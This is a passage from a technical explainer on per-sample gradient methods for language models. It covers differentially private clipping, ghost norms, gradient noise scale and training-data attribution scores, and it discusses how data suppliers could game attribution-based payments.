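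In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) compute exact inner products between the gradients of training and validation examples in a single backward pass, and use them to value the training data. They report that the fastest version runs as fast as ordinary training if the GPU has enough memory. One way to get A and G for both the training and validation examples is to add the validation example to the batch and leave its gradient out of the update.

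It is sometimes more efficient to store one gradient. Suppose an auditor wants to compare the gradients of thousands of examples with the average gradient V of a validation set. In each layer, V has the same shape as W, so AV has the same shape as G. Multiplying AV and G entry by entry and adding up the results gives the inner product of g_i and V. If V is g_2, then AV for example 1 is (−2, 2), and the inner product is (−2) × 3 + 2 × 0 = −6, as before. This method takes one extra matrix multiplication per layer and needs no T-by-T matrix, so it suits long texts. However, it requires memory for V, which across all layers has as many entries as the model has parameters.

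### Clipping each example

Most of the work on ghost norms comes from differentially private SGD, or DP-SGD, a form of training that limits what a model can reveal about any one example. DP-SGD clips each per-sample gradient and then adds random noise in proportion to the clipping limit. For a limit C, the trainer multiplies each g_i by

c_i = min(1, C / norm of g_i)

With C = 5, g_1 has a norm of 6.7, so clipping multiplies it by 0.745 to give (2.24, 0; 4.47, 0). Clipping leaves g_2 unchanged because its norm, 2.8, is below 5. The clipped sum is (0.24, 2; 4.47, 0), compared with (1, 2; 6, 0) without clipping.

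Ordinary training code often includes gradient clipping too, but that step scales down the summed gradient. Here it would reduce the norm of the sum from 6.4 to 5 and keep the two examples' contributions in the same proportion. Per-sample clipping changes that proportion, giving relatively more weight to examples with small gradients, so it usually changes the direction of the update as well. This distortion doesn't seem to have hurt much in the language models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned, since the best results came from a limit so low that almost every gradient exceeded it.

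Once the trainer knows the factors c_i, an ordinary backward pass can compute the clipped sum without separate gradients, because the sum is the gradient of the weighted loss c_1 × L_1 + … + c_B × L_B, where L_i is the loss on example i and the factors are held constant. *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (Lee and Kifer, 2020) developed a two-pass method from this. The first backward pass computes the per-sample gradients of one layer, adds their squared norms to a running total for each example, and discards them before the next layer. The second pass differentiates the weighted loss. At a batch size of 128, training ran 54 to 94 times as fast as with naive clipping, which handles the examples one by one.

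Li and colleagues found that storing per-sample gradients for even one layer at a time took too much memory in language models, because of the embedding table and the output layer. For a table with 50,000 tokens and 768 numbers per token, the gradients of 32 examples take 4.9 GB. For texts of 512 tokens, the matrices AAᵀ and GGᵀ take 67 MB for the whole batch. Ghost clipping computes the norms from these matrices in the first backward pass. It still needs the second backward pass, which is unchanged, but it uses almost the same amount of memory as non-private training.

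### When the T-by-T matrices are too large

The earlier layer, with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, has 16.8 million weights. For a text of 2,048 tokens, AAᵀ and GGᵀ together have 2T² = 8.4 million entries, half as many as the gradient. For 8,192 tokens they have 134 million, eight times as many as the gradient. At 4 bytes per entry, they take up 537 MB for one text in one layer, so materialising the gradient is clearly better.

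*Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (2022) makes this choice separately for every layer. For a layer with d inputs and p outputs, it uses the ghost norm if 2T² is less than pd and materialises the gradient otherwise. The rule matters most in image networks, where T is the number of positions in a layer's output. The first layer of VGG16, an image classifier from the previous section's timing table, has 50,176 positions and only 1,728 weights. The ghost norm would need 5 billion entries per image for this layer. The last convolutional layers each have 196 positions and 2.4 million weights, and the ghost norm needs only 77,000 entries per image for each of them.

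For most low-rank adapters, the rule favours materialising the gradient. A 4,096 by 8 matrix has 32,768 weights, so materialising its gradient takes no more memory than the ghost norm once a text reaches 128 tokens.

The method that uses less memory is not always faster. The ghost norm takes about T²(p + d) multiplications per example, and materialising the gradient takes Tpd. For the 4,096-wide layer, these counts are equal at 2,048 tokens, while the memory requirements are equal at about 2,900. Between the two lengths, the ghost norm saves memory but takes longer, so the 2022 paper also gives a version of the rule that chooses by speed. At 8,192 tokens, the ghost norm needs four times as much arithmetic as materialising. Software could compute the T-by-T matrices in small blocks and discard each block after summing its entries, which would solve the memory problem but leave the amount of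 arithmetic unchanged.

### Removing the second backward pass

*Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called book-keeping. Ordinary training does three multiplications in each layer, which take roughly equal compute: one for the forward pass, one to pass the output gradient back to the previous layer, and one for the weight gradient. Ghost clipping repeats the last two in its second backward pass, for a total of five, and also computes the norms.

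Book-keeping keeps G for every layer instead of discarding it after the first pass. Once the norms for the whole model are known, the software multiplies each example's rows of G by c_i and computes AᵀG. In the running example with C = 5, the scaled rows are (2.24, 0) and (−1, 1), and the product is the clipped sum from above, (0.24, 2; 4.47, 0). Keeping G saves one of the five multiplications. Bu and colleagues save another by never computing the unclipped weight gradient, which private training doesn't use, leaving three, the same as in ordinary training. In the final paragraph of the 2015 report, Goodfellow had already suggested rescaling the rows of G and repeating the last multiplication.

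On GPT-2, book-keeping used 3% more arithmetic and less than 1% more memory than ordinary training, and ran at 83% of the speed. The model was trained to write restaurant descriptions, which are short. The method is less efficient on longer texts because computing the norms then adds proportionally more arithmetic. In the 4,096-wide layer, ghost norms add about 2% to the arithmetic of training at 100 tokens, but a third at 2,048 tokens.

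In *FlashDP*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested book-keeping on GPT-2 with texts of 1,024 tokens, and it reached only 54% to 70% of the speed of ordinary training. They were comparing it with their own method, and all the private methods in the test clipped each layer separately, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those of Bu and colleagues. Still, you would expect a slowdown with longer texts from the arithmetic. Storing G for every layer also takes memory, and in one of these tests book-keeping used a third more memory than ordinary training.

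### Tied weights and unusual layers

Adding up squared norms over layers assumes that no two layers share parameters. Many language models break this assumption by tying their weights, which means using one table both to look up the input tokens and to score the possible next tokens. The table's gradient is then the sum of an input part and an output part, and its squared norm is

squared norm of input part + squared norm of output part + 2 × (inner product of the two parts)

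Suppose the two parts of the gradient have squared norms of 45 and 8 and an inner product of 6. The squared norm of their sum is 45 + 8 + 2 × 6 = 65. Leaving out the cross term gives 53, and so a norm of 7.3 instead of 8.1. With C = 5, the clipped gradient would then have a norm of 5.5, above the limit that the privacy guarantee depends on. If the inner product were −6, the trainer would clip more than necessary, which is harmless for privacy.

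El Mais, Chehab and colleagues (2026), in *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings*, derive this cross term and write that they know of no way to compute it without materialising the gradients. However, the inner-product formula can do it. On the input side, each position s adds its output gradient to the row of its own token. On the output side, each position t adds the vector that enters the scoring layer to every row, multiplied by the gradient of that row's score. The two parts overlap only in the rows of tokens that occur in the text. The inner product is therefore a sum over pairs of positions, and each term is the product of two numbers:

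- the inner product of the output gradient at s and the vector at t
- the gradient of the score that position t gives to the token at position s

Both sets of numbers fit in T-by-T matrices. *DPFormer* (2023) had already described Phantom Clipping, which extends ghost clipping to a shared embedding table.

El Mais and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and a smaller version of it on three text classification tasks, and the models with separate tables used over 60% less memory than the tied ones. If the cross term can be computed without materialising the gradients, most of that difference probably comes from the software rather than from tying itself. This doesn't affect their other result, that the models with separate tables were up to 4.74 percentage points more accurate under private training. But a second table gives GPT-2 about 39 million more parameters, so the two versions differ in size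 as well as in tying.

New types of layer need new formulas. *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (Kunwar et al., 2026) extends ghost clipping to adapters that represent a weight change as a chain of small arrays. Existing software supported ordinary low-rank adapters but not these. The method saves the intermediate results as the input passes along the chain, then uses them to compute the exact gradient norm for each array. If an unusual layer has no formula, it is still possible to materialise the gradients for that layer alone and add their squared norms to the total.

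### Estimating the norm with random projections

For long texts in wide layers, both T² and pd are large. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid both by estimating the norm. The method draws a random p × k matrix R whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1/k. Multiplying G by R shortens each row from p numbers to k. Multiplying Aᵀ by the result gives a d × k matrix whose squared norm equals, on average, the squared norm of the gradient.

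With one column and g_1 = (3, 0; 6, 0), the product is (3r, 6r), where r is the first entry of R, and the estimate is 45r². If r is 0.5, the estimate is 11, and if r is 1.5, it is 101. Using more columns reduces the error. With k = 32, which Ullah and colleagues use, the typical error for g_1 is about 25% of the squared norm, or 12% of the norm. This is the worst case because both rows of g_1 point in the same direction, and the error is smaller for a gradient whose rows point in many directions.

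For the 4,096-wide layer and 8,192 tokens, the estimate needs about half a million numbers in memory, compared with 16.8 million for the materialised gradient, and a 64th of the arithmetic. Measured savings in peak memory were smaller. When Ullah and colleagues tested the layers of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, on texts of 4,096 tokens, peak memory fell by 15% to 40%, depending on the layer. In the largest layer, the memory needed for the norm itself fell by 99%, but A and G must still be stored, and they take up most of the rest. The team measured each layer separately, so the saving for a full training run could differ.

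When a norm estimate is too low, the example enters the update with a norm above the limit C, so the privacy analysis requires more noise. At the strictest privacy setting tested, the noise multiplier (the ratio of noise to C) rose 7%, from 4.073 to 4.354. Accuracy there in classifying news articles was 67.1% with exact norms and 64.3% with estimated ones. A refined estimator that handles the gradient's largest components separately reached 70.6%, but took nearly three times as long as the simple one in the largest layer. With three runs per method and standard deviations of 3.5 to 6.8 points, these accuracies don't show which method is best. At looser settings, exact and estimated clipping had similar accuracies.

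Estimated norms are also good enough for finding examples with unusually large gradients, but the method is less suitable for inner products. Using the same R for two gradients gives an unbiased estimate, but with k = 32 the typical error in a single layer can be as large as a quarter of the product of their norms. An error that large would hide the mean cosine between text prompts in the Gemma-4 study, which was 0.018.

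### Fused kernels

A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU, and a fused kernel does several steps of a calculation without writing the intermediate results to the GPU's main memory. FlashDP, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, uses fusion to compute each per-sample gradient only once. It loads blocks of A and G into the small, fast memory on the chip, computes a block of each example's gradient there, and adds up the squared entries. After combining the sums from all blocks of a layer, it clips the gradients and adds them together. FlashDP is designed as a single kernel, but the blocks are hard to synchronize partway through, so the implementation launches a series of kernels, one example after another.

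In the GPT-2 tests, FlashDP used the same amount of memory as ordinary training and ran at 64% to 89% of its speed. For the largest GPT-2 model tested, with a batch size of 1, FlashDP used 24.8 GB and Opacus used 39.9 GB. On Llama-13B, with four Nvidia A100 GPUs, FlashDP reached 90% of the speed of ordinary training.

FlashDP sets a separate clipping limit for each layer instead of a single limit for the whole model. The norm over all layers is only available at the end of the backward pass, and by then FlashDP has already clipped and summed the gradients of the later layers. With two layers and limits of 3 and 4, the norm of the whole clipped gradient is still at most 5, because 3² + 4² = 5², but its direction can change. If an example's gradient has a norm of 1 in the first layer and 6 in the second, separate limits leave norms of 1 and 4, while a single limit of 5 would reduce both in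 proportion, to 0.8 and 4.9, and preserve the direction. Wang, Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which clipping by layer was about as accurate as a single limit for language models, but they compared FlashDP only with other methods that clip by layer.

The fused kernel of Dadsetan and colleagues computes something else. Their optimiser needs the spread of the gradients for each parameter, so the kernel goes through the examples one at a time and keeps two running totals for each weight, one of the gradients and one of their squares. For the running example, the totals are:

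```
sum =  1  2      sum of squares =  13  4
       6  0                        36  0
```

The entries on the right add up to 53, the sum of the squared norms, 45 + 8. But we can't tell from them how much of the 53 belongs to each example, so we can't use these totals for per-sample clipping or to find unusual examples.

The kernel also accounts for only part of the fall in step time from 1.59 to 1.046 times that of AdamW. In complete training runs, storing the statistics in lower precision reduced the ratio from 1.58 to 1.35. Measuring the spread only within each GPU's share of the batch reduced it to 1.21, and the kernel, together with sending data between GPUs during the backward pass, reduced it to 1.08. The figure of 1.046 comes from timing individual steps of a later version, which the team has not used for a complete run. Measuring the spread within each GPU's share requires the examples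 to be assigned to GPUs at random. If one GPU gets all the long texts, the method misses the differences between GPUs and underestimates the spread.

Dadsetan and colleagues calculate that their kernel saves the most when texts are short and layers are wide, because the per-sample gradients are then large compared with A and G. In their runs, with 2,048 tokens, the gradients were only about a fifth to a quarter the size of A and G.

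### Memory, compute and exactness

The table compares the methods for a layer with d inputs and p outputs, a batch of B examples and T rows per example. Memory is the number of additional values to store, and compute is the approximate number of multiplications for the norms or sums.

| Method | Additional memory | Compute | Backward passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materialise everything (Opacus) | Bpd, for all layers at once | BTpd | 1 | Exact gradients and norms |
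| Fast gradient clipping | Bpd, one layer at a time | BTpd | 2 | Exact norms |
| Ghost clipping | 2BT², one layer at a time | BT²(p + d) | 2 | Exact norms |
| Mixed ghost clipping | The smaller of Bpd and 2BT² | Depends on the choice in each layer | 2 | Exact norms |
| Book-keeping with the mixed choice | As above, plus G for all layers | As above | 1 | Exact norms |
| Randomised clipping | About k(BT + Bd + p) | BTk(p + d) | 2 | Estimated norms; C can be exceeded |
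| FlashDP | Almost none in the GPT-2 tests | BTpd | 1 | Exact norms for each layer; no single limit for the model |
| Fused kernel of Dadsetan and colleagues | pd, for the sum of squares | BTpd | 1 | Sums over the batch; no norms for single examples |

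## Finding which training examples moved the model

An auditor can rank the examples in a batch by gradient norm without any test data or record of earlier steps. In the running example, g_1 has a squared norm of 45 and g_2 has 8, so the auditor would read example 1 first. Example 1's share of the update is even larger. The summed gradient (1, 2; 6, 0) has a squared norm of 41, which is the sum of its inner products with g_1 (39) and g_2 (2).

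An example may have a large gradient norm because its label is wrong, its text is garbled, or it is just rare or difficult. If the loss is a sum over tokens, long texts also tend to have larger gradients. An auditor can therefore use the norms only to choose which examples to read. To find the examples behind a particular behaviour, the auditor has to compare each example's gradient with the gradient of a loss that measures that behaviour.

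### How far the examples in a batch agree

*Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* calls two gradients conflicting if their inner product is negative, as it is for g_1 and g_2. The gradient noise scale measures agreement across all examples with one number. It is the variance of the per-sample gradients, summed over all parameters, divided by the squared norm of the mean gradient over all the data the batches come from.

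Averaging B gradients divides the variance by B. The noise scale is therefore the batch size at which the noise in an update has the same squared norm as the signal. If the noise scale is 1,000 and a batch has 100 examples, the noise has ten times the squared norm of the signal, and the update depends mostly on which examples were drawn.

The squared norm of a batch's mean gradient overestimates that of the true mean, because it includes some of the noise. Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, use estimators that McCandlish and colleagues had proposed in 2018 to remove this bias. If M is the average of the squared norms of the g_i, and N is the squared norm of their mean, the estimators are

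squared norm of the true mean ≈ (B × N − M) / (B − 1)

total variance ≈ (M − N) / (1 − 1/B)

In the running example, M is 26.5 and N is 10.25. The variance estimate is 16.25 / 0.5 = 32.5, which is plausible, but the estimate for the squared norm is 20.5 − 26.5 = −6. A squared norm can't be negative, and the ratio of the two estimates, −5.4, is useless as a batch size. The squared-norm estimator equals the average inner product over all pairs of different examples, which here is the inner product of g_1 and g_2. This estimator is correct on average but can be far off for a single small batch.

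One solution is to average both estimates over many batches before dividing. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) computed M from the gradient norms of single examples and averaged over 4,096 batches of 64 examples. Gray and colleagues found in a simulation that, for a given amount of data, using single examples gives a smaller error than comparing the gradients of larger groups, such as those on different machines.

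If all gradients have the same norm and their mean cosine is c, the noise scale is (1 − c)/c. In the Gemma-4 study, the mean cosine between text prompts was 0.018, which would give a noise scale of about 55 prompts.

Trainers have mostly used the noise scale to choose the batch size, including for GPT-3. Gray and colleagues found a way to track it with less computation. In a language model of 111 million parameters, the noise scale of the normalisation layers alone predicted that of the whole model, which was about 1.4 times as large. Their GPU kernel computes the per-sample gradient norms for these layers without slowing down training. A schedule that gradually raised the batch size, following the noise scale, cut training time by 18%. The underlying theory predicts that the noise scale should respond to changes in either the learning rate or the batch size, but only the learning rate had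 the predicted effect.

Later work casts doubt on the noise scale as a guide to batch size. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* measured the largest efficient batch directly, by comparing the loss at different batch sizes. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the noise scale can be orders of magnitude below these measurements and can follow a different trend during training. *OpenGNS* (2026) presents an open dataset of noise scales across vision, language and diffusion models, which should make it easier to see where the estimate works. The noise scale is still informative for an auditor, because it measures noise relative to signal whether or not the theory of batch size holds.

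The examples' gradients can also agree more on some parameters than on others. Dadsetan and colleagues divide each entry of the mean gradient by its standard error, estimated from the spread within the batch, and their optimiser takes smaller steps where this score is close to zero. In the running example, the top-left entries are 3 and −2, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard error of 2.5, so the score is 0.2. The bottom-left entries are 6 and 0, with a mean of 3 and a standard error of 3, so the score is 1. The evidence for lowering the bottom-left weight is therefore stronger than for lowering the top-left one, though two examples are far too few to rely on.

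The mean gradient, and therefore the update, may contain little information about how the examples differ. Xu (2026), in *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*, trained a small transformer on modular addition and found the direction in which the gradients of 512 examples differed most. The cosine between that direction and the mean gradient was 0.07, 0.05 and 0.35 at three points in training. These figures come from one run of one small model.

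An auditor who only wants to know which examples cluster together doesn't need to store their gradients. A 512-by-512 table of the gradients' inner products takes 1 MB and, after centring, can be used to compute each example's position along the directions in which the gradients vary most.

### Adding up effects over a training run

The first-order formula gives the effect of one example at one step. Garima and colleagues' method, TracIn, adds up these effects over every step in which the example was in the batch:

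score of example i = sum over those steps of (η / B) × (g_i · g_test)

Here g_test is the gradient of the loss on the test example at the same parameters. A positive score means the example lowered the test loss. If an example was in three batches, with inner products of 6, 2 and −1, and η/B was 0.01 each time, its score is 0.01 × (6 + 2 − 1) = 0.07. Someone who has only checkpoints can compute the inner products at those checkpoints and assume each one is typical of the steps around it.

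Wang, Mittal and colleagues derived the same sum from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Each player's share is the average amount the gain rises when that player joins, taken over all possible joining orders. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, including that the shares add up to the total gain. Earlier versions of Data Shapley treated a whole training run as the game, which required retraining the model on many subsets of the data.

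In-Run Data Shapley treats each training step as a separate game whose players are the examples in the batch. A subset's gain is how much the test loss would have fallen if the step had used only that subset, starting from the actual parameters. Each example's score is the sum of its Shapley values over the run. To first order, the gains of the examples in a step add, so each example's Shapley value is the inner product of its gradient with the test-loss gradient, times the learning rate. Summing these values over the run gives the TracIn score. On GPT-2, the first-order estimate of the change in loss was generally within 10% of the true change.

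The second-order version, which was generally within 4%, takes curvature into account. With the factor 1/B included in η, the score at one step is

η × (g_i · g_test) − (η² / 2) × (g_i · H(g_1 + g_2 + … + g_B))

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the test loss. Multiplying H by a small change in the parameters gives the resulting change in g_test. The extra term matters when a batch contains near-copies. Suppose a step on one text lowers the test loss by 0.75, and a step on that text and an identical copy lowers it by 1, because the second copy has less left to teach. Whichever copy joins first gets 0.75 and the other gets 0.25, so the Shapley value of each is 0.5. In this example, the first-order score would be 1 for each copy, which is twice the true total.

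Computing the second-order scores for GPT-2 small on the Pile, a large collection of texts, took about twice as long as ordinary training, while the first-order scores added very little time. In a subset of about 10 billion tokens, around 16% of the training texts had negative second-order scores against the Pile's own validation set. When Wang, Mittal and colleagues removed the texts with negative scores and retrained the model, it reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps. Some of the removed texts were clearly low in quality, but others may just have been unlike the validation set and could be useful for other purposes.

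The scores also changed over the run. When the test text was mathematical, general web pages helped during the first few steps, then had negative scores for a while before settling near zero. A method that uses only the final model would miss this early contribution. For the same test text, scientific papers from arXiv contributed far out of proportion to their share of the data.

Another experiment took a training text and scored about 320,000 texts against rewritten versions of it. The original ranked first for a paraphrase and about 32nd for a heavy paraphrase. For a new text on a similar topic, it ranked about 142nd to 146th, while a search based on shared words ranked it about 20,900th. Wang, Mittal and colleagues conclude that some owners of training data should receive royalties even when a model's output does not resemble their work. The ranking alone is weak evidence for this, because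 two texts on the same topic can have similar gradients even if the model needed neither to learn the topic. Testing whether the model needed a text would require training a model without it.

All these scores describe the actual run, which limits how well they can predict a run without the example. Removing an example at step 100 changes the parameters at the start of step 101, and so the gradients at every later step. If a thousand documents contain the same fact, each may have lowered the loss, but removing any one of them would make almost no difference.

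*Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* uses similar scores to choose data during fine-tuning, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its method, PartitionSel, favours examples that match the validation gradient and penalises those similar to examples it has already picked. It replaces H with the identity matrix to avoid computing it, so the penalty only needs inner products between training examples. When PartitionSel chose half of each batch of 128, a model of 3 billion parameters averaged 63.6% on eight mathematics tests, compared with 60.1% for random selection. Random selection was about one percentage point better on one of the eight, GSM8K. The paper also reports fewer conflicting pairs in the selected batches. These results are good evidence that the inner products contain useful information about groups of examples, though they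 are little help in judging whether any single example's score is right.

### Why Adam needs a different formula

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second to get the step. A given gradient therefore moves a parameter less when that parameter's gradients are usually large, and this rescaling can reverse the sign of an example's effect.

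If g_1 = (3, 0; 6, 0) and the test gradient is (−2, 2; 2, 0), their inner product is −6 + 12 = 6, so under SGD a step on example 1 lowers the test loss. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its typical size, the square root of the second average. If that size is 1 for the top-left weight and 12 for the bottom-left weight, the inner product becomes −6/1 + 12/12 = −5, so under Adam the same gradient raises the test loss.

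Adam's first average also spreads an example's effect over later steps, whose batches may not contain it. With the usual setting, 10% of a batch's gradient enters the current step, 9% the next, 8.1% the one after, and so on. A score computed only from the example's own step therefore misses most of this effect.

*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, from February 2026, derives a score from Adam's own update. It treats the typical gradient sizes as fixed at their values from the previous step to make the calculation fast. The score then has two parts, and the useful one is the inner product of g_i with the test gradient, after dividing each entry by its typical size. Division usually breaks the simple product form that ghost inner products rely on, but the previous section's method for comparing every example with one stored gradient still works.

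The other part is the effect of momentum left over from earlier steps. It is the same for every example in the batch, so it does not help tell them apart. Adding it to each score also credits the current batch with progress that earlier batches made.

The paper gives several correlations between SGD and Adam scores, and they measure different things. Shapley values from repeated retraining with SGD and with Adam have a correlation of 0.06. Values from retraining are noisy, and we can't tell how much of the disagreement is noise without knowing how well two sets of values for the same optimiser agree. The low correlation therefore doesn't establish that an example's value depends almost entirely on the optimiser. The abstract's figure of 0.11 has a similar problem if it comes from the paper's comparison of separate SGD and Adam runs.

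The most relevant comparison for an auditor is between each formula and the measured effect of one Adam step on each example, within a single Adam run. The Adam formula had a correlation of 0.999 with the measured effect. The SGD formula had a correlation of 0.84, or 0.74 according to another passage in the paper, so it is a rough guide. The fast version of the Adam formula had a correlation of 0.98 with the full one, but only 0.75 in the first ten steps of training. It ran at 95% of the speed of ordinary training on GPT-2 small.

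The paper repeated the test with rewritten texts on an 82-million-parameter model, ranking about 1,000 training texts. The table gives the average rank of the original text, where 1 is best.

| Test text | Word search | SGD formula | Adam formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial copy | 1.0 | 166.4 | 3.4 |
| Paraphrase | 1.4 | 150.0 | 6.6 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 169.8 | 192.6 | 96.6 |
| Similar topic | 328.4 | 233.0 | 69.4 |

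The Adam formula was better than the SGD formula in every row. But the SGD ranks are hard to reconcile with the results of Wang, Mittal and colleagues, who also used the SGD formula as a stand-in for Adam and ranked the original first among 320,000 texts for both copies and paraphrases. The two studies used different models, data and training lengths, so it isn't clear which result is typical. In both, word search was best for copies and light paraphrases, and it takes almost no compute.

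In a further test on film reviews, retraining without the 10% of examples with the lowest Adam scores gave 88.8% accuracy, compared with 87.0% after removing a random 10%. When 30% was removed, the gap was 0.8 percentage points, or about seven of the 872 validation reviews. When the test was repeated with SGD scores and SGD training, accuracy fell much further as more data was removed. The paper presents this as evidence against SGD scores, but accuracy was also poor after random removal, so SGD training is the more likely cause. Even with SGD, removing the lowest-scored examples gave accuracy 2.6 to 5.2 points higher than random removal.

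### Scores computed after training

Influence functions estimate what would happen if the trainer removed an example and trained the model to convergence again. They come from statistics, where one of their first uses was to detect outliers. The derivation assumes that the parameters are at a minimum of the average training loss, so the gradients of all n examples add up to zero. Removing example i leaves a total gradient of −g_i, and the parameters move until the curvature of the loss cancels it. To first order this gives

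change in parameters = H⁻¹g_i / n

change in test loss = g_test · (H⁻¹g_i) / n

where H is now the Hessian of the average training loss. With a single parameter, a curvature of 4, 100 examples, g_i = 2 and g_test = 3, removing the example moves the parameter by 2 / 400 = 0.005 and raises the test loss by 0.015.

The inverse Hessian reduces an example's influence in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the other examples hold the parameters in place there. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and the test gradient is (1, 1). An example with gradient (10, 0) has an inner product of 10 with the test gradient, but its influence before dividing by n is only 10 / 100 = 0.1. An example with gradient (0, 2) has an inner product of 2 and an influence of 2, so it ranks below the first example by inner product but above it by influence.

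Large neural networks rarely satisfy the assumptions. Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, and the loss may be flat in some directions, so that H⁻¹ does not exist, or curve downwards, so that H⁻¹ gives misleading results. A common remedy is to replace H with an approximation that has no negative curvature and add a small constant to its diagonal, but the scores then depend on the constant. Retraining might also lead to a different minimum, which the formula cannot predict.

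The Hessian is also far too large to store. For one layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. A widely used approximation builds it from two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, one for the layer inputs A and one for the output gradients G, which together have 34 million entries. This approximation ignores the curvature between layers and treats A and G as unrelated. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used this type of approximation to apply influence functions to large language models.

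TRAK (Park et al., 2023) instead shrinks each gradient to k numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix, which preserves inner products on average. For a model with one billion parameters and a million examples, the full gradients take up 4 million GB, but the shortened ones take up 16 GB when k = 4,096. The typical error of an inner product is about 1/√k of the product of the two norms, or 1.6% for this k, so a projection of this size can pick out only the examples whose gradients align with the test gradient much more than average.

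TRAK then treats the model's output as a linear function of the parameters near their final values. This lets it use a standard formula for how removing a training example affects a linear classifier, with the shortened gradients as inputs. It replaces the Hessian with a k-by-k matrix of their products, and gives little weight to examples that the model already classifies with confidence. The linear approximation may hold for small changes to a finished model, but it cannot describe how the network learned its features. Park and colleagues average the scores over several independently trained models to reduce noise, which takes too much compute for a large language model.

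Both methods use the final parameters and do not need a record of the batches, but they need a gradient for every candidate example. Computing these gradients for a whole training set takes about as much compute as one pass of training. The results also describe the training procedure more than the particular run, especially when TRAK averages over models. TracIn or In-Run Data Shapley is better suited to questions about one run.

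### Checking scores by retraining

The standard test of an attribution method is to retrain on random subsets. The tester draws perhaps 100 random halves of the training set, trains a model on each, and records its loss or output on the test example. The method's prediction for each half is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The test result is the rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded values, so a method that orders the subsets correctly gets a perfect result even if the sizes of its predictions are wrong.

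Random initial parameters and random batch order also change the outcome, so the tester should train several models on each subset and average the results. Otherwise this noise would keep the correlation below 1 even for perfect scores. Removing a single example is usually a noisier test, because its effect may be much smaller than the difference between two runs on the same data.

This test takes too much compute for large models. Training GPT-2 small took Wang, Mittal and colleagues about four days on one A100, so training 100 models on half the data would take about 200 days of GPU time, before any repeats. Researchers therefore use tests that need less compute, such as removing the lowest-scored examples, finding the source of a paraphrase, or predicting the effect of one step. None of these can replace retraining on subsets, because a score can predict single steps almost perfectly,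 as the Adam formula does, and still be wrong about how the model would have turned out if trained without the example.

Sums of scores also can't represent every kind of dependence. Suppose a model gives a false answer if either of two documents is in the training set. Removing only one changes nothing, but removing both corrects the answer, so no fixed pair of scores predicts every case. Random halves of the training set omit both documents only a quarter of the time, so the test can give a good average correlation even if the scores fail in the case an investigator cares about.

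Another common failure is that training examples with large gradients tend to rank near the top whatever the test example, because they have large inner products with many test gradients. Dividing by the norm of g_i corrects for this, but it also lowers the rank of examples that did move the model a long way, so it is best to look at both rankings.

### How a data supplier can raise its own score

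If a trainer pays suppliers according to attribution scores, the suppliers have a reason to manipulate the scores. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studies a scheme that pays for the 100 highest-scoring training examples for each validation example. The supplier contributes data repeatedly, so it can learn from one version of the model before contributing to the next. It can make only small changes to real examples and cannot see the model's parameters, the other training data or the scores.

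One attack exploits the bias towards large gradients. The supplier changes an image slightly so that the current model is less confident about it, but keeps the correct label. The loss on the image rises, and its gradient and score tend to rise too. The supplier needs access only to the model's predictions. A wrong label would also give a large gradient, but the example would probably harm the model and get a negative score.

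In the other attack, the supplier trains its own models on similar data and changes its examples so that their gradients have larger inner products with the gradients of likely validation examples. The supplier must know the type of data and the training method, but its models only need an architecture similar to the real model's. The attack still roughly doubled the supplier's share of the payments when the real model had 18 layers and the supplier's had 9.

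| Model and data | Scoring method | Share before | Share after the first attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, handwritten digits | Influence functions | 0.98% | 6.31% |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | TRAK | 1.12% | 6.68% |
| ResNet-18, photographs | TRAK | 0.95% | 1.76% |
| Small language model, Shakespeare | TRAK | 0.35% | 0.92% |

In the three image tests, the supplier provided 100 of 11,000 training examples. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on the digits but raised the share to 1.25% on the photographs, so some of the increase there did not depend on the attack's design. The models were all small, and it is unclear how well the attacks would work on a modern language model.

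Wang, Deng and colleagues also show that, for influence functions, changing a few examples in a large dataset barely alters the scores computed from the retrained model. This explains why an attack designed against the old model works on the new one.

Dividing scores by gradient norm should weaken the attack based on large gradients, but would do less against the attack that aims for alignment with the validation set. A buyer can keep the validation examples secret and replace them often. It can also retrain without a supplier's data before making a large payment, because inflating a score does not make the data more useful. Suppliers, too, have reason to distrust the scores, because the trainer chooses the validation examples, and a different choice can lower a supplier's score. A supplier of poisoned data instead wants a low score, and a later section covers attempts to find such data by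 its gradients.

### Investigating one bad output

Suppose a language model gives a dangerous answer to a medical question, and the investigator has the training data, checkpoints and the optimiser's saved averages. A reasonable order of work is:

1. Choose what to measure. The loss on the bad answer alone will bring up many texts about the same illness. The difference between the log-probabilities of the bad answer and a correct one is more specific, and its gradient is just the difference between two gradients.
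2. Search the training data for the words of the answer. This finds copies and close paraphrases cheaply, and sometimes settles the matter.
3. Compute the chosen measure at every checkpoint to find when the model began to prefer the bad answer. If this happened between two checkpoints, the batches in that interval are the first to examine.
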